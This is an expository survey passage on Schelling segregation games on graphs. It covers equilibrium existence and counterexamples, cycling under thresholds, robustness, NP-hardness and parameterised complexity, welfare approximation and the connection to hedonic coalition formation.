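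In the earlier example on five nodes, the agents went from R B R B _ through R _ R B B and _ R R B B to R R _ B B. The potential rises from 1/3 to 5/3, 7/3 and then 8/3. Any value strictly between 0 and 1/2 could replace the 1/3 in the definition of the potential. With 0, the last jump in the example would leave the potential unchanged at 2. With 1/2, the potential would not change when an agent jumps from a node with two empty neighbours to one between a red and a blue agent.

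Proving that an equilibrium exists on a star, which is one central node with any number of leaves, doesn't require a potential function. Every placement with an agent in the centre is an equilibrium for both jumps and swaps, even if most agents have utility 0. An agent on a leaf has the centre as its only neighbour, so it gains nothing by moving to another leaf. If the agent in the centre jumped to an empty leaf, it would have no neighbours and its utility would be 0. Its utility would also be 0 if it swapped with an agent of another type, because that agent would become its only neighbour.

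### A tree with no equilibrium

Chauhan and colleagues stated in 2018 that with two types and no favourite positions, an equilibrium exists on every graph, for both jumps and swaps. Agarwal and colleagues disproved this with two counterexamples, both small trees (connected graphs without cycles).

The tree for swaps has ten nodes: a root, three middle nodes adjacent to it, and two leaves on each middle node. Five agents are red and five are blue, so there are 252 ways to colour the tree. In every colouring, two agents want to swap. To show this, by the rule above, it is enough to find a leaf agent with utility 0 and an agent of the other colour, not its neighbour, with utility below 1.

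At least two of the three middle nodes hold agents of the same colour. We call that colour red and number the branches so that these two nodes are in branches 1 and 2. There are three cases.

1. **Branches 1 and 2 each have a blue leaf.** The red agent in the middle of branch 1 has a blue neighbour, so its utility is at most 2/3. The blue leaf agent of branch 2 has utility 0. If they swap, the red agent gets 1, because its only neighbour is the red agent in the middle of branch 2. The blue agent gets at least 1/3, because branch 1 has a blue leaf.
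2. **One of these branches has only red leaves, and the root is blue.** Let it be branch 1. It uses up three red agents and the middle of branch 2 a fourth, so branch 2 must have a blue leaf. The red agent in the middle of branch 1 has two red neighbours and the blue root, which makes 2/3. It swaps with the blue leaf agent of branch 2. The red agent goes from 2/3 to 1 and the blue agent from 0 to 1/3.
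3. **One of these branches has only red leaves, and the root is red.** Again let it be branch 1. All five red agents now have their places, so both leaves of branch 2 and all of branch 3 are blue. The red agent at the root has two red neighbours and one blue. It swaps with a blue leaf agent of branch 2, and again the utilities go from 2/3 to 1 and from 0 to 1/3.

No placement is stable, so the agents can never stop moving. The table shows their moves starting from the third case. It gives the colour of each middle node first, then the colours of its two leaves in brackets.

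| Root | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Branch 3 | Next swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | R (R R) | R (B B) | B (B B) | Root with a leaf of branch 2 |
| B | R (R R) | R (R B) | B (B B) | Middle of branch 1 with the blue leaf of branch 2 |
| B | B (R R) | R (R R) | B (B B) | Root with a leaf of branch 1 |

The third row is the first row with the colours exchanged and the branches in another order, so the agents can repeat the pattern indefinitely. The number of same-type edges is 6 in every row. Each swap involves a leaf, which has one neighbour, and a node with three, and this difference of two is just enough to stop the count from rising.

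The tree for jumps has the same ten agents and one more node, a leaf attached to the root. One node is always empty, and wherever it is, some agent wants to jump.

- If the extra leaf is empty, let the root be red. The other four red agents cannot exactly fill branches of three nodes, so some branch is mixed. A red agent there has a blue neighbour and would get utility 1 beside the root.
- If the root is empty, let the agent on the extra leaf be red. It has no neighbours, so it jumps to the root if any middle node is red. If all middle nodes are blue, the other red agents sit on leaves with utility 0 and would get 1/4 at the root.
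- If a middle node is empty, its two leaf agents have no neighbours. If they share a colour, either gains by jumping to the middle node. If not, the one whose colour matches the root gains.
- If a leaf of a branch is empty, let the agent in the middle of that branch be red. The root, the extra leaf and the other two branches make up eight connected nodes. Five agents of one colour cannot fill them, so somewhere among them a red agent has a blue neighbour. It would get utility 1 on the empty leaf.

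Neither example requires agents to demand a perfect share. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the swap tree has no equilibrium for any threshold above 2/3, and the jump tree has none for any threshold above 3/4. They also give larger trees for every number of types.

Graphs with cycles can also lack a swap equilibrium. Kreisel, Boehmer and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Equilibria in Schelling Games* that they believe is the first on a graph other than a tree. The graph has three central nodes, all adjacent to one another, and each has three leaves. With five agents of one type and seven of the other, no placement is stable. Each centre and its leaves form a group of four, and neither 5 nor 7 is a multiple of 4. Some leaf agent therefore always has a centre of the other type as its only neighbour and can find a partner for a swap. With four agents of one type and eight of the other,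 each type can fill whole groups, and that placement is an equilibrium. Whether an equilibrium exists can therefore depend on how many agents there are of each type, as well as on the graph.

### Thresholds and cycles

A lower threshold makes it easier for the agents' moves to end, but how much easier depends on the kind of move. The table combines results from Chauhan and colleagues with those from Echzell and colleagues. "Can cycle" means that on at least one graph of that kind, a sequence of improving moves returns to its start.

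| Moves | Regular graph, δ neighbours per node | Any graph |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps, two types | Always end | Always end if τ ≤ 1/2, can cycle if τ > 1/2 |
| Swaps, three or more types | Always end | Can cycle for every τ |
| Jumps | Always end if τ ≤ 2/δ, can cycle if τ > 2/δ | Can cycle for every τ > 0 |

The limit for jumps is 2/δ because, up to that value, two own-type neighbours are always enough to make an agent content. An agent that wants to jump therefore has at most one, and it never jumps to a node where it would have fewer. Either it gains an own-type neighbour, or it keeps the same number and has fewer neighbours of other types. Echzell and colleagues give each edge between agents of different types weight 1 and each edge with exactly one empty end a weight just below 1/2. The total weight falls in both cases, so its negative is a potential function.

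On a ring, δ is 2 and the limit is 1, so jumps end for every threshold. On a grid with eight neighbours and joined edges, the limit is only 1/4. Schelling's hand experiments mostly used higher thresholds, so this theorem does not guarantee that a process like his stops. The result for τ > 2/δ does not show that such a process may fail to stop either, because the cycle in that result occurs on a specially built regular graph, not a grid.

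One version of the cycle of jumps for general graphs, with τ = 1, uses a graph of twelve nodes. Seven nodes are all neighbours of one another, and each holds a blue agent. The other five form a path, numbered 1 to 5; four of them hold red agents and one is empty. Three of the blue agents' nodes are also neighbours of node 2, another three are neighbours of node 4, and the seventh is a neighbour of both node 1 and node 5.

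| Nodes 1 to 5 | The only profitable jump | The jumper's utility |
|---|---|---|
| R _ R R R | From node 1 to node 2 | 0 to 1/4 |
| _ R R R R | From node 4 to node 1 | 2/5 to 1/2 |
| R R R _ R | From node 5 to node 4 | 0 to 1/4 |
| R R R R _ | From node 2 to node 5 | 2/5 to 1/2 |

At the start, the red agent at node 1 has only a blue neighbour. It jumps to node 2, where it has three blue neighbours and one red neighbour, the agent at node 3. The agent at node 4 now gains by jumping to node 1. Two of its five neighbours are red, but at node 1 it would have one red neighbour out of two, the agent now at node 2. When it leaves node 4, the agent at node 5 loses its only red neighbour and is as badly off as the first agent was. The same two steps then take place from the other end of the path. After four jumps, the red agents occupy the same nodes as at the start, though not all of them are at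 their original nodes. The blue agents never gain by jumping.

For other thresholds, Echzell and colleagues replace the groups of three blue agents with larger ones. In a large enough group, an agent with two red neighbours is below even a very low threshold, so the cycle exists for every positive τ. Lenzner (2025), in *Dynamics of Schelling Games*, calls it a best response cycle, meaning that each agent that moves makes the best move available to it. Each move is also the only improving move any agent has at that point, so changing the order of turns cannot break the cycle.

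This game does have an equilibrium. In it, red agents occupy nodes 1, 2 and 3 and one of the three extra neighbours of node 2, another of those three is empty, and blue agents occupy all the remaining nodes. The empty node then has two red and five blue neighbours. The red agents on the path have utilities of 1/2, 3/4 and 1/2, and would get at most 2/7 by moving there. The fourth red agent would still get 1/6, and the blue agent on the third extra neighbour would still get 2/3. Every other blue agent would do worse, so no agent gains by moving. However, agents who start from any of the four placements in the table can never reach this equilibrium by improving jumps.

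When moves can cycle, there are three possibilities. The agents may cycle if they move in one order but reach an equilibrium if they move in another. They may be unable to reach an equilibrium from some starting points, as in the twelve-node game. Or there may be no equilibrium, as on the two trees. A game is weakly acyclic if, from every placement, some sequence of improving moves leads to an equilibrium. The twelve-node game is not weakly acyclic, and neither are the games that Echzell and colleagues constructed for swaps on general graphs. For jumps on regular graphs, they proved only that cycles exist. Bilò and colleagues found that on grids with diagonal neighbours, swaps between two types can cycle but an equilibrium always exists.

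### Swaps between neighbours only

The swaps on the ten-node tree all involve agents who are not neighbours. Bilò and colleagues studied the game in which only neighbours may swap. They argue that this restriction is realistic because people want to stay close to their work or their children's school, and they trace it back to Schelling. Every ordinary swap equilibrium remains stable under the restriction, which only removes possible swaps, but other placements become stable too.

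On a tree, such a local equilibrium always exists, for any number of types. We can build one by choosing a root and filling the tree from the leaves upwards, placing all agents of the first type, then all of the second, and so on. No node receives an agent until every node below it is full. If two neighbours have different types, the upper one belongs to the later type, so no agent of its type is at or below the lower node. If it moved down, all its neighbours would be of other types, so its utility would be 0 and it would not gain from the swap.

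On the ten-node tree, one way to do this is to fill all of branch 2 and the leaves of branch 1 with red agents and the remaining nodes with blue agents (the third row of the table of swaps). The swap that upsets this assignment is between the root and a leaf of branch 1, which are two steps apart, so the restriction prevents it.

Bilò and colleagues proved that with two types, if only neighbouring agents can swap, the swaps also always end on grids with diagonal edges. A few of these swaps lower the number of same-type edges by 1, for example when an agent leaves an inner node for a corner. But before this can happen again at the same place, other swaps must raise the number by more than 1.

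### How many changes an equilibrium can survive

An equilibrium may not survive when agents leave or connections close. Kreisel and colleagues call a swap equilibrium $r$-edge-robust if it remains an equilibrium after the removal of any $r$ or fewer edges. They define robustness to the removal of nodes in the same way, where removing a node also removes its agent. They consider two types of agents and leave out jump equilibria because their robustness depends heavily on the number of empty nodes.

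Losing an edge can make an equilibrium unstable only if the edge joins two agents of the same type. If an edge between a red and a blue agent disappears, both agents have a higher share of neighbors of their own type, and each one's node becomes less attractive to the other type. The table gives the least and most robust equilibria that Kreisel and colleagues found for games with enough agents of each type. Each entry is the number of edges or nodes that an equilibrium can lose, wherever they are, and still be stable.

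| Graph | Edges | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| All nodes are neighbours of one another | 0 | All |
| Ring | 0 | 0 |
| Path | From 0 to all | From 0 to all |
| Grid with four neighbours | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

The first row shows how far the two measures can diverge. When all nodes are neighbours of one another, swapping agents changes nobody's utility, so every placement is an equilibrium. This remains true after removing a node, which leaves a smaller graph of the same kind, but removing a single edge can destroy an equilibrium. With two red and two blue agents, for example, everybody has utility 1/3. If the edge between the two red agents is removed, their utilities drop to 0. A red agent and a blue agent can then both gain by swapping. The red agent goes from 0 to 1/3, and the blue agent goes from 1/3 to 1/2 because its new node has only two neighbours left.

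The choice of equilibrium affects robustness to edge removal most on a path. R R B B R R is an equilibrium, but if the edge between nodes 1 and 2 is removed, the red agent at node 2 has only a blue neighbour. It then swaps with the blue agent at node 4, which raises its utility from 0 to 1/2 and the blue agent's from 1/2 to 1. The placement R R R R B B, however, remains an equilibrium no matter how many edges are removed. Only one of its edges joins agents of different types, and only the two agents at the ends of that edge could want a better position. If they swapped with each other, neither would have a neighbour of its own type. A ring has no such placement because at least two of its edges always join agents of different types.

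On the grid, too, the more robust equilibrium has fewer mixed edges. If each colour fills half of the columns in a single block, the placement remains an equilibrium after the loss of any one edge or node. If one red column stands at the left edge, followed by all the blue columns and then the other red ones, a single loss at the corner is enough to break the equilibrium. On grids of at least four by four nodes with at least five agents of each type, every equilibrium can be broken by removing two suitably chosen edges.

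Leaves can make equilibria more robust. Kreisel and colleagues proved that if every node with more than one neighbour has at least α more leaf neighbours than non-leaf neighbours, then every swap equilibrium survives the loss of any α edges or any α nodes. The graph with three centres and nine leaves meets this condition with α = 1. With four agents of one type and eight of the other, it has an equilibrium that survives the loss of any one edge or node, but with five and seven it has no equilibrium.

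### What is still undecided

Agarwal and colleagues left open which graphs and thresholds guarantee an equilibrium. Deciding whether a given game has an equilibrium is NP-complete, so a simple test that covers every game is unlikely. The results above also leave several narrower questions open.

For swaps between two types, an equilibrium always exists if τ is at most 1/2, and the ten-node tree has none if τ is above 2/3. Between these values, Echzell and colleagues show that agents can get caught in a cycle, but not that a game can lack an equilibrium. The unresolved range is wider for jumps, where cycles exist for every positive τ but the eleven-node tree is known to lack an equilibrium only when τ is above 3/4. On grids with diagonal neighbours, the existence proof of Bilò and colleagues covers two types but not three. They also leave open whether a local equilibrium exists on every graph.

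*Metric Hedonic Games on the Line* (2026) proves that swaps always end when the graph consists of separate groups of nodes, with an edge between every two nodes in the same group and no edges between groups. The groups can differ in size, so the graph need not be regular.

Jumps on regular graphs can cycle, but the known cycles do not settle whether an equilibrium always exists. Lenzner still gave 2/δ in 2025 as the threshold up to which jumps are sure to end. With τ = 1, there is therefore no known guarantee of an equilibrium for regular graphs with three or more neighbours per node, including a grid with joined edges. *Variety-Seeking Jump Games on Graphs* (2025) showed that jumps can also cycle when agents want neighbours of many different types, even if every node has three neighbours and only three nodes are empty. A potential function therefore cannot prove in general that those games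 have an equilibrium either.

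## How hard is it to find a stable or a good placement?

There are 252 ways to place five red and five blue agents on the ten-node tree, and a computer can quickly check each of them for stability. With twenty agents of each colour on forty nodes, there are about 138 billion placements, and each further pair of agents roughly quadruples the number. An efficient method would have to find an equilibrium, or show that none exists, without checking every placement. Such a method probably doesn't exist for general graphs, because the problem is NP-complete.

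A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-complete problem has such an algorithm.

### The clique reduction

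A clique is a set of nodes that are all neighbours of one another, and deciding whether a graph contains a clique of $s$ nodes is NP-complete. Agarwal and colleagues showed how to turn any such question into a jump game that has an equilibrium exactly when the graph contains a clique of that size. A fast test for whether a jump game has an equilibrium would therefore also give a fast test for cliques.

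Their game has $s$ strategic agents, all of them red, with $s$ at least 5. Everyone else is stubborn. The strategic agents can choose nodes in three regions:

- **The copied graph** is the graph in which we are looking for a clique. Each of its nodes is also a neighbour of $s-2$ stubborn blue agents.
- **The outside option** has $s-2$ nodes. Each has the same $4s$ neighbours, of whom $2s+1$ are stubborn red agents and $2s-1$ are stubborn blue agents.
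- **The gadget** has three nodes, $x$, $y$ and $z$, of which $x$ and $y$ are neighbours. The stubborn neighbours of $x$ are 1 red and 2 blue agents, those of $y$ are 41 red and 80 blue, and those of $z$ are 5 red and 7 blue.

Suppose that the copied graph contains a clique of size $s$ and the red agents fill it. Each then has $s-1$ red and $s-2$ blue neighbours. The utilities in the clique and in the outside option are

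$$\frac{s-1}{2s-3} = \frac12 + \frac{1}{4s-6} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{2s+1}{4s} = \frac12 + \frac{1}{4s}.$$

For $s = 5$ these are $4/7 \approx 0.571$ and $0.55$. Elsewhere in the copied graph an agent would have at most $s-1$ red neighbours, and an agent who moves alone to the gadget gets at most $5/12$. No agent gains by jumping, so the placement is an equilibrium.

If there is no clique of size $s$, any group of red agents in the copied graph includes one with at most $s-2$ red neighbours. Its utility is at most 1/2, so it jumps to the outside option if there is room. The outside option has room for all but two of the agents. In the copied graph, those two would have at most one red neighbour each and a utility of at most 1/4, so they prefer the gadget, where every node offers at least 1/3. But the gadget has no stable placement for two agents:

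| Occupied nodes | Profitable jump | The jumper's utility |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ and $y$ | From $y$ to $z$ | 42/122 to 5/12 (0.344 to 0.417) |
| $x$ and $z$ | From $x$ to $y$ | 1/3 to 41/121 (0.333 to 0.339) |
| $y$ and $z$ | From $z$ to $x$ | 5/12 to 1/2 (0.417 to 0.5) |

The last jump leads back to the first row.

For swaps, Agarwal and colleagues used the same plan, with the ten-node tree as the gadget. If there is no clique, five red and five blue strategic agents remain on the tree, where no placement is stable. Each tree node also has equal numbers of stubborn red and blue neighbours, which keep all utilities there close to 1/2.

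### Hardness without stubborn agents

These proofs work only if the stubborn agents stay put. In the jump game with $s = 5$, a blue agent next to the copied graph has only red neighbours once the red agents have filled the clique. If it were strategic, it would have utility 0 there and could get 9/20 by jumping to the outside option. Each such jump would change the utilities that the proof compares.

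Kreisel and colleagues proved that both problems remain NP-complete with two types and no stubborn agents. Their proof replaces each stubborn agent with a strategic one that has a good reason to stay. They start from a game in which every free node has at least one stubborn neighbour of each colour. They attach many leaves to each stubborn agent's node and add agents of the same colour to fill them. They also connect the nodes of all stubborn agents of the same colour to one another.

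Let Δ be the largest number of neighbours that any node had before these additions. An agent that replaces a stubborn one has a utility above $\Delta/(\Delta+1)$ when its leaves are full. A free node always has a neighbour of the opposite colour, so moving there would give this agent at most $(\Delta-1)/\Delta$. For Δ = 4, the agent has more than 0.8 and could get at most 0.75, so it stays.

It is harder to show that the larger game has no new equilibria with the colours in the wrong places. Kreisel and colleagues therefore treat the two colours differently. The part of the graph meant for red agents consists of a very large number of stars, with all their centres connected to one another. Each star has one node fewer than there are blue agents. In the swap game, blue agents who settle there usually leave some star with both colours, which makes a profitable swap possible. They could fill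 exactly one star, but the agent at its centre would then have so many red neighbours that it would gain by moving next to the one blue agent left outside. The proof for jumps is harder because it must also show that none of these nodes stays empty.

In the 2024 version of the paper, Kreisel and colleagues show that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a swap equilibrium exists if every node with more than one neighbour has at least as many leaf neighbours as other neighbours. The graph with three centres and nine leaves meets this condition.

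### An algorithm for trees

Some trees have no equilibrium, but for a fixed number of types it is possible to find out in polynomial time whether a given tree has one. The algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues chooses a root and fills in a table for every node, working from the leaves to the root. Each entry in a node's table stands for a summary of how agents might occupy that node and everything below it. The algorithm marks the entry as true if some placement fits the summary and no agent below the node would gain by jumping to another place below it. For jumps with two types, a summary contains:

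- the colour of the agent at the node, or the fact that the node is empty;
- the numbers of red and blue agents in this part of the tree, and among the node's children;
- lower limits on the utilities of the red and blue agents below the node;
- upper limits on what a red or a blue agent could get by jumping to an empty node there.

To combine two branches, the algorithm only has to check that the worst-off red agent in each branch would not gain by jumping to the best empty node for red agents in the other, and do the same for blue agents. It doesn't need to know where every agent sits. At the root, it looks for a true entry that uses all the agents and leaves no profitable jump to or from the root. It can also reconstruct an equilibrium from the entries. A similar algorithm works for swaps.

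The running time is polynomial in $n^k$, where $k$ is the number of types. It is polynomial in $n$ for any fixed $k$, but the exponent grows with $k$. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the exponent has to depend on $k$.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but that does not make it practical. With two types, the size of one table is bounded by $3n^{18}$ entries. For the eleven-node tree with ten agents, that bound is $3 \times 10^{18}$, although the game has only 2,772 placements if we treat agents of the same colour as interchangeable. Checking every placement is far easier for a game this small.

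### The best placement is hard to find too

Even when a planner assigns agents to nodes and the placement need not be stable, finding one with the highest welfare is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as an NP-complete problem. Agarwal and colleagues gave a short proof that again uses cliques. They take any graph, add a stubborn blue agent who is a neighbour of every node, and place $s$ red agents. A red agent with $r$ red neighbours has utility $r/(r+1)$, so welfare reaches $s-1$ only if the red agents form a clique. With three red agents, a triangle gives 2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 = 2, while a path gives 1/2 + 2/3 + 1/2 = 5/3. They also showed that maximising integration is NP-hard.

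Bullinger, Suksompong and Voudouris (2020), in *Welfare Guarantees in Schelling Segregation*, proved that maximising welfare is NP-hard even with two types, no stubborn agents, no empty nodes and a regular graph. If every node has δ neighbours, each mixed edge (an edge between a red and a blue agent) lowers the utility of both agents by 1/δ. With $M$ mixed edges, welfare is therefore

$$\mathrm{SW} = n - \frac{2M}{\delta}.$$

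If there are $s$ red agents, they have $s\delta$ neighbours in total, counting a node once for each red agent next to it. Each edge between two red agents adds two to this total, so $M$ equals $s\delta$ minus twice the number of red–red edges. $M$ is smallest when the red agents form a clique, if there is one. An algorithm that computes the maximum welfare could therefore also decide whether the graph contains a clique of size $s$.

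On these same graphs, a swap equilibrium is easy to find. Each profitable swap adds same-type edges, so the agents soon run out of profitable swaps. Each of these swaps also raises welfare, which is 2/δ times the number of same-type edges. But the agents may stop at a placement that no single swap can improve, even though a much better one exists.

When the graph has empty nodes, a placement may give every agent utility 1, but Bullinger and colleagues proved that deciding whether such a perfect placement exists is NP-complete. Finding a Pareto-optimal placement, where no change could help one agent without hurting another, is therefore also hard. If a perfect placement exists, every Pareto-optimal placement is perfect, so finding any Pareto-optimal placement would show whether a perfect one exists.

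An easier goal is to give every agent at least one neighbour of its own type. Bullinger and colleagues showed that a polynomial-time algorithm can always find such a placement when there are no empty nodes, every node has at least two neighbours and there are at least two agents of each type.

### Half of the maximum welfare

For two types on a connected graph, Bullinger and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves roughly half of the maximum welfare. The idea is to see what a random placement would achieve. If there are empty nodes, choose a connected part of the graph with exactly $n$ nodes and place $r$ red and $b$ blue agents there at random. Each neighbour of a blue agent is equally likely to be any of the other $n-1$ agents, of whom $b-1$ are blue. A blue agent's expected utility is therefore $(b-1)/(n-1)$, no matter how many neighbours it has. Adding up the agents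 of both colours gives an expected welfare of

$$\frac{b(b-1) + r(r-1)}{n-1} \ge \frac{n}{2} - 1.$$

At least one placement must be as good as the average. To find one, the algorithm fills the nodes one at a time. For each node, it calculates the expected welfare with a red agent there and with a blue agent there, assuming the remaining agents are placed at random, and chooses the colour that gives the higher value. The expected welfare never falls, so the finished placement is at least as good as the average. The average is at least about $n/2$ and welfare cannot exceed $n$, so the placement achieves at least about half of the maximum.

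On a path of four nodes with two red and two blue agents, R R B B has welfare 3, R B B R has 1 and R B R B has 0, so the average is 4/3. Suppose the algorithm starts with a red agent at node 1. Placing a red agent at node 2 gives R R B B, with welfare 3, while placing a blue agent there leaves R B B R and R B R B, with an average of 1/2. The algorithm therefore chooses red and finds the best placement.

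If all nodes are neighbours of one another and the colours are equally numerous, every placement has the average welfare, so a guarantee that depends only on $n$ cannot be higher. But the average is also the maximum in this case, so the example does not rule out a fast algorithm that always achieves more than half of the maximum. Agarwal and colleagues list whether one exists as an open question. The existing algorithm also ignores stability, so agents may want to leave the placement it finds.

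### When few agents, types or neighbours help

Parameterised complexity is the study of whether a problem becomes easy when some feature of it, the parameter, is small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if it has an algorithm in which the parameter can increase the running time but not the exponent of the input size. An XP algorithm runs in polynomial time for each fixed value of the parameter, but the exponent may grow with the parameter, as in the tree algorithm's $n^k$. A W[1]-hard problem has no FPT algorithm unless the classes FPT and W[1] are equal, which researchers consider unlikely.

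*The Parameterized Complexity of Welfare Guarantees in Schelling Segregation* (Deligkas, Eiben and Goldsmith, 2022) applies these ideas to finding a placement with maximum welfare. The table gives its main results. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree, and trees have treewidth 1.

| What is small | Difficulty of maximising welfare |
|---|---|
| Number of blue agents, with empty nodes | NP-hard even with one blue agent |
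| Total number of agents | W[1]-hard |
| Number of neighbours per node | NP-hard even if every node has three |
| Number of agents and of neighbours per node | FPT |
| Number of types, on trees | W[1]-hard |
| Number of types and treewidth | XP |
| Number of agents and treewidth | FPT |

The problem becomes easier when the number of agents and the number of neighbours per node are both small, but not when only one of them is, because a large graph then has room to keep the colours apart. Suppose there are $r \ge 2$ red agents and $b \ge 2$ blue agents, and no node has more than Δ neighbours. Deligkas and colleagues showed that everyone can have utility 1 if some connected part of the graph has at least $(\Delta+1)\,r\,(1+\Delta b)$ nodes. With two red and two blue agents and Δ = 3, 56 nodes are enough. If all connected parts are smaller, only the $r+b$ largest ones matter, and a computer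 can search them.

The problem is hard even on trees when there are many types. Suppose three paths of four nodes each are attached to a central node, and two types have six agents each. Everyone can have utility 1 only if the central node is empty and each path contains a single type. This is impossible because six agents cannot exactly fill paths of four nodes. If two paths of two nodes replace one of the longer paths, each type can fill one path of four and one of two. With many paths and types, finding such a division is the bin-packing problem, with types as bins and paths as items. Bin packing is W[1]-hard when the number of bins is the parameter.

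### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The hardness results above assume either that P ≠ NP or that FPT ≠ W[1]. In other work, researchers often derive more precise lower bounds on running times from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve the logic problem 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables $n$. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than $n$.

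Any lower bound for Schelling games that relies on this hypothesis, such as a claim that no algorithm can do much better than $n^k$, is therefore no longer supported. The NP-completeness results still hold because the new algorithm does not run in polynomial time. The W[1]-hardness results also hold, but there is now less reason to believe that FPT and W[1] differ, since the hypothesis would have implied that they do.

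The refutation does not make large Schelling games practical to solve. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### What hardness means for predicting behaviour

Kreisel and colleagues justify the study of equilibria by arguing that, in realistic settings, unstable placements last only a short time before the agents reach an equilibrium. This cannot be true of every game that has an equilibrium unless P equals NP, because deciding whether a game has an equilibrium is NP-complete. Suppose that the agents always reached an equilibrium within $n^3$ moves whenever one existed. A computer could then decide whether one exists in polynomial time, by simulating $n^3$ moves and checking whether they led to an equilibrium.

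The same argument applies to any other polynomial limit on the number of moves. It also applies if the agents follow a cleverer rule than moving whenever they gain, as long as a computer can simulate the rule efficiently. In some games, then, an equilibrium exists but is a poor prediction, because the agents would take too long to find it or might never find it.

These hardness results concern the worst case, and their proofs use highly artificial graphs. The jump gadget depends on the difference between 1/3 and 41/121, and the construction without stubborn agents attaches huge numbers of leaves to selected nodes. The proofs do not show that such games are common or that a real street network would cause similar difficulty. Equilibrium is a safer prediction when there is also a limit on how long agents need to reach it, as there is for swaps on regular graphs and jumps on paths and rings.

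## In what sense is this coalition formation?

Agents are also sure to stop moving eventually when the graph consists of separate cliques, with no edges between them. An agent who picks a node on such a graph is picking a set of companions, so the Schelling game becomes a hedonic game, a model of coalition formation that goes back to Drèze and Greenberg in 1980. Papers on Schelling games often mention this connection, which is exact for separate cliques but not for most other graphs, where neighbourhoods overlap. The ten-node tree lacks an equilibrium only because its neighbourhoods overlap.

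### Hedonic games

In a hedonic game, the agents divide into coalitions, with each agent in exactly one. An agent cares only about who is in its own coalition. With $n$ agents, each agent could be in $2^{n-1}$ different coalitions, too many to rank one by one, so researchers mostly study games in which a short formula gives each agent's ranking.

*The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (Bogomolnaia and Jackson, 2002) studies additively separable games. In these games, each agent assigns a number to every other agent, and its utility is the sum of the numbers it assigns to the other members of its group. The game is symmetric if any two agents assign each other the same number. *Fractional Hedonic Games* (Aziz, Brandl and colleagues, 2017) divides the sum by the size of the group, including the agent itself. Modified fractional games, which go back to *On Defining and Computing Communities*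 (Olsen, 2012), divide it by the number of other members instead.

Suppose that each agent has a type and assigns a value of 1 to every other agent of its own type and 0 to everyone else. The table shows the utility of an agent who shares a group with $f$ others of its own type and $e$ of other types. The last row gives the fraction of the group that is of the agent's type, counting the agent itself.

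| Kind of game | Utility | Alone | $f=1$, $e=0$ | $f=3$, $e=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additively separable | $f$ | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Fractional | $f/(f+e+1)$ | 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| Modified fractional | $f/(f+e)$ | 0 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Share counting oneself | $(f+1)/(f+e+1)$ | 1 | 1 | 4/5 |

The basic Schelling game uses the modified fractional formula as its utility. The four formulas are similar but lead to different choices. An agent prefers the group of five to a single companion of its own type in a fractional game, but prefers the single companion in a modified fractional game. If an agent counts itself, it is as happy alone as in a group of any size made up only of its own type.

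Inspired by Schelling, Aziz and colleagues defined a game with the opposite preference, called Bakers and Millers. Millers sell flour to bakers, so each agent wants many of the other type nearby and few competitors. If everyone shares one location, no agent or group will leave. The types' shares of any group add up to 1, so if one type had a smaller share in a breakaway group than in the whole population, another type would have a larger share, and its members would refuse to go.

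### Choosing a node as choosing a group

*Metric Hedonic Games on the Line* states that hedonic games are Schelling games on a graph of disconnected cliques, with the same utilities and the same notion of stability. For $n$ agents, the graph can consist of $n$ cliques of $n$ nodes each. An agent's neighbours are then exactly the other agents in its clique. A jump within a clique changes no one's neighbours, while a jump to another clique replaces all of the agent's neighbours. A clique always has room for an agent from another clique, and an agent with companions can always find an empty clique if it wants to be alone.

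With the basic utility, a jump equilibrium on this graph is therefore equivalent to a Nash stable partition in a modified fractional hedonic game. Such a partition divides the agents into groups so that no single agent gains by leaving its group. Using fewer cliques limits the number of groups, and using smaller ones limits their size. If every node is occupied, agents can only swap places, so the group sizes stay fixed.

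If we call an agent and its neighbours a coalition, a connected graph that is not a clique does not divide the agents into separate coalitions. Such a graph has two nodes that are not neighbours. On a shortest path between them, the first three nodes are $u$, $v$ and $w$, where $v$ is a neighbour of both $u$ and $w$, but $u$ and $w$ are not neighbours of each other. The coalition of the agent at $v$ therefore contains the agents at $u$ and $w$, but neither of those two is in the other's coalition.

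In the placement R R B B on a path, for example, the coalition of the agent at node 2 contains the agents at nodes 1 to 3, and the coalition of the agent at node 3 contains those at nodes 2 to 4. The agent at node 2 also belongs to both its neighbours' coalitions, so when it moves, it changes all three. Agarwal and colleagues call this overlap a fundamental difference between Schelling games and hedonic games.

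### The entropy potential

For separate groups, Alimi and colleagues found a potential function that works for any number of types. Let $n_g$ be the number of agents in group $g$, and $n_g^j$ the number of those who are of type $j$. The potential is

$$\Phi = \sum_g \log \frac{n_g!}{n_g^1!\; n_g^2! \cdots n_g^k!}.$$

The fraction is a multinomial coefficient, the number of different colour patterns the group's members can make by standing in a row. An evenly mixed group can make many patterns, but a group of a single type can make only one, so the logarithm of the fraction is 0.

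Suppose that each agent wants its group to have a high share of agents of its own type, counting itself. In the table, one group starts with three red agents and one blue agent, and the other starts with one red and three blue.

| Group 1 | Group 2 | Patterns | Φ | Next move | Mover's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R R R B | R B B B | 4 × 4 = 16 | log 16 ≈ 2.77 | Red agent joins group 1 | 1/4 to 4/5 |
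| R R R R B | B B B | 5 × 1 = 5 | log 5 ≈ 1.61 | Blue agent joins group 2 | 1/5 to 1 |
| R R R R | B B B B | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 | None | |

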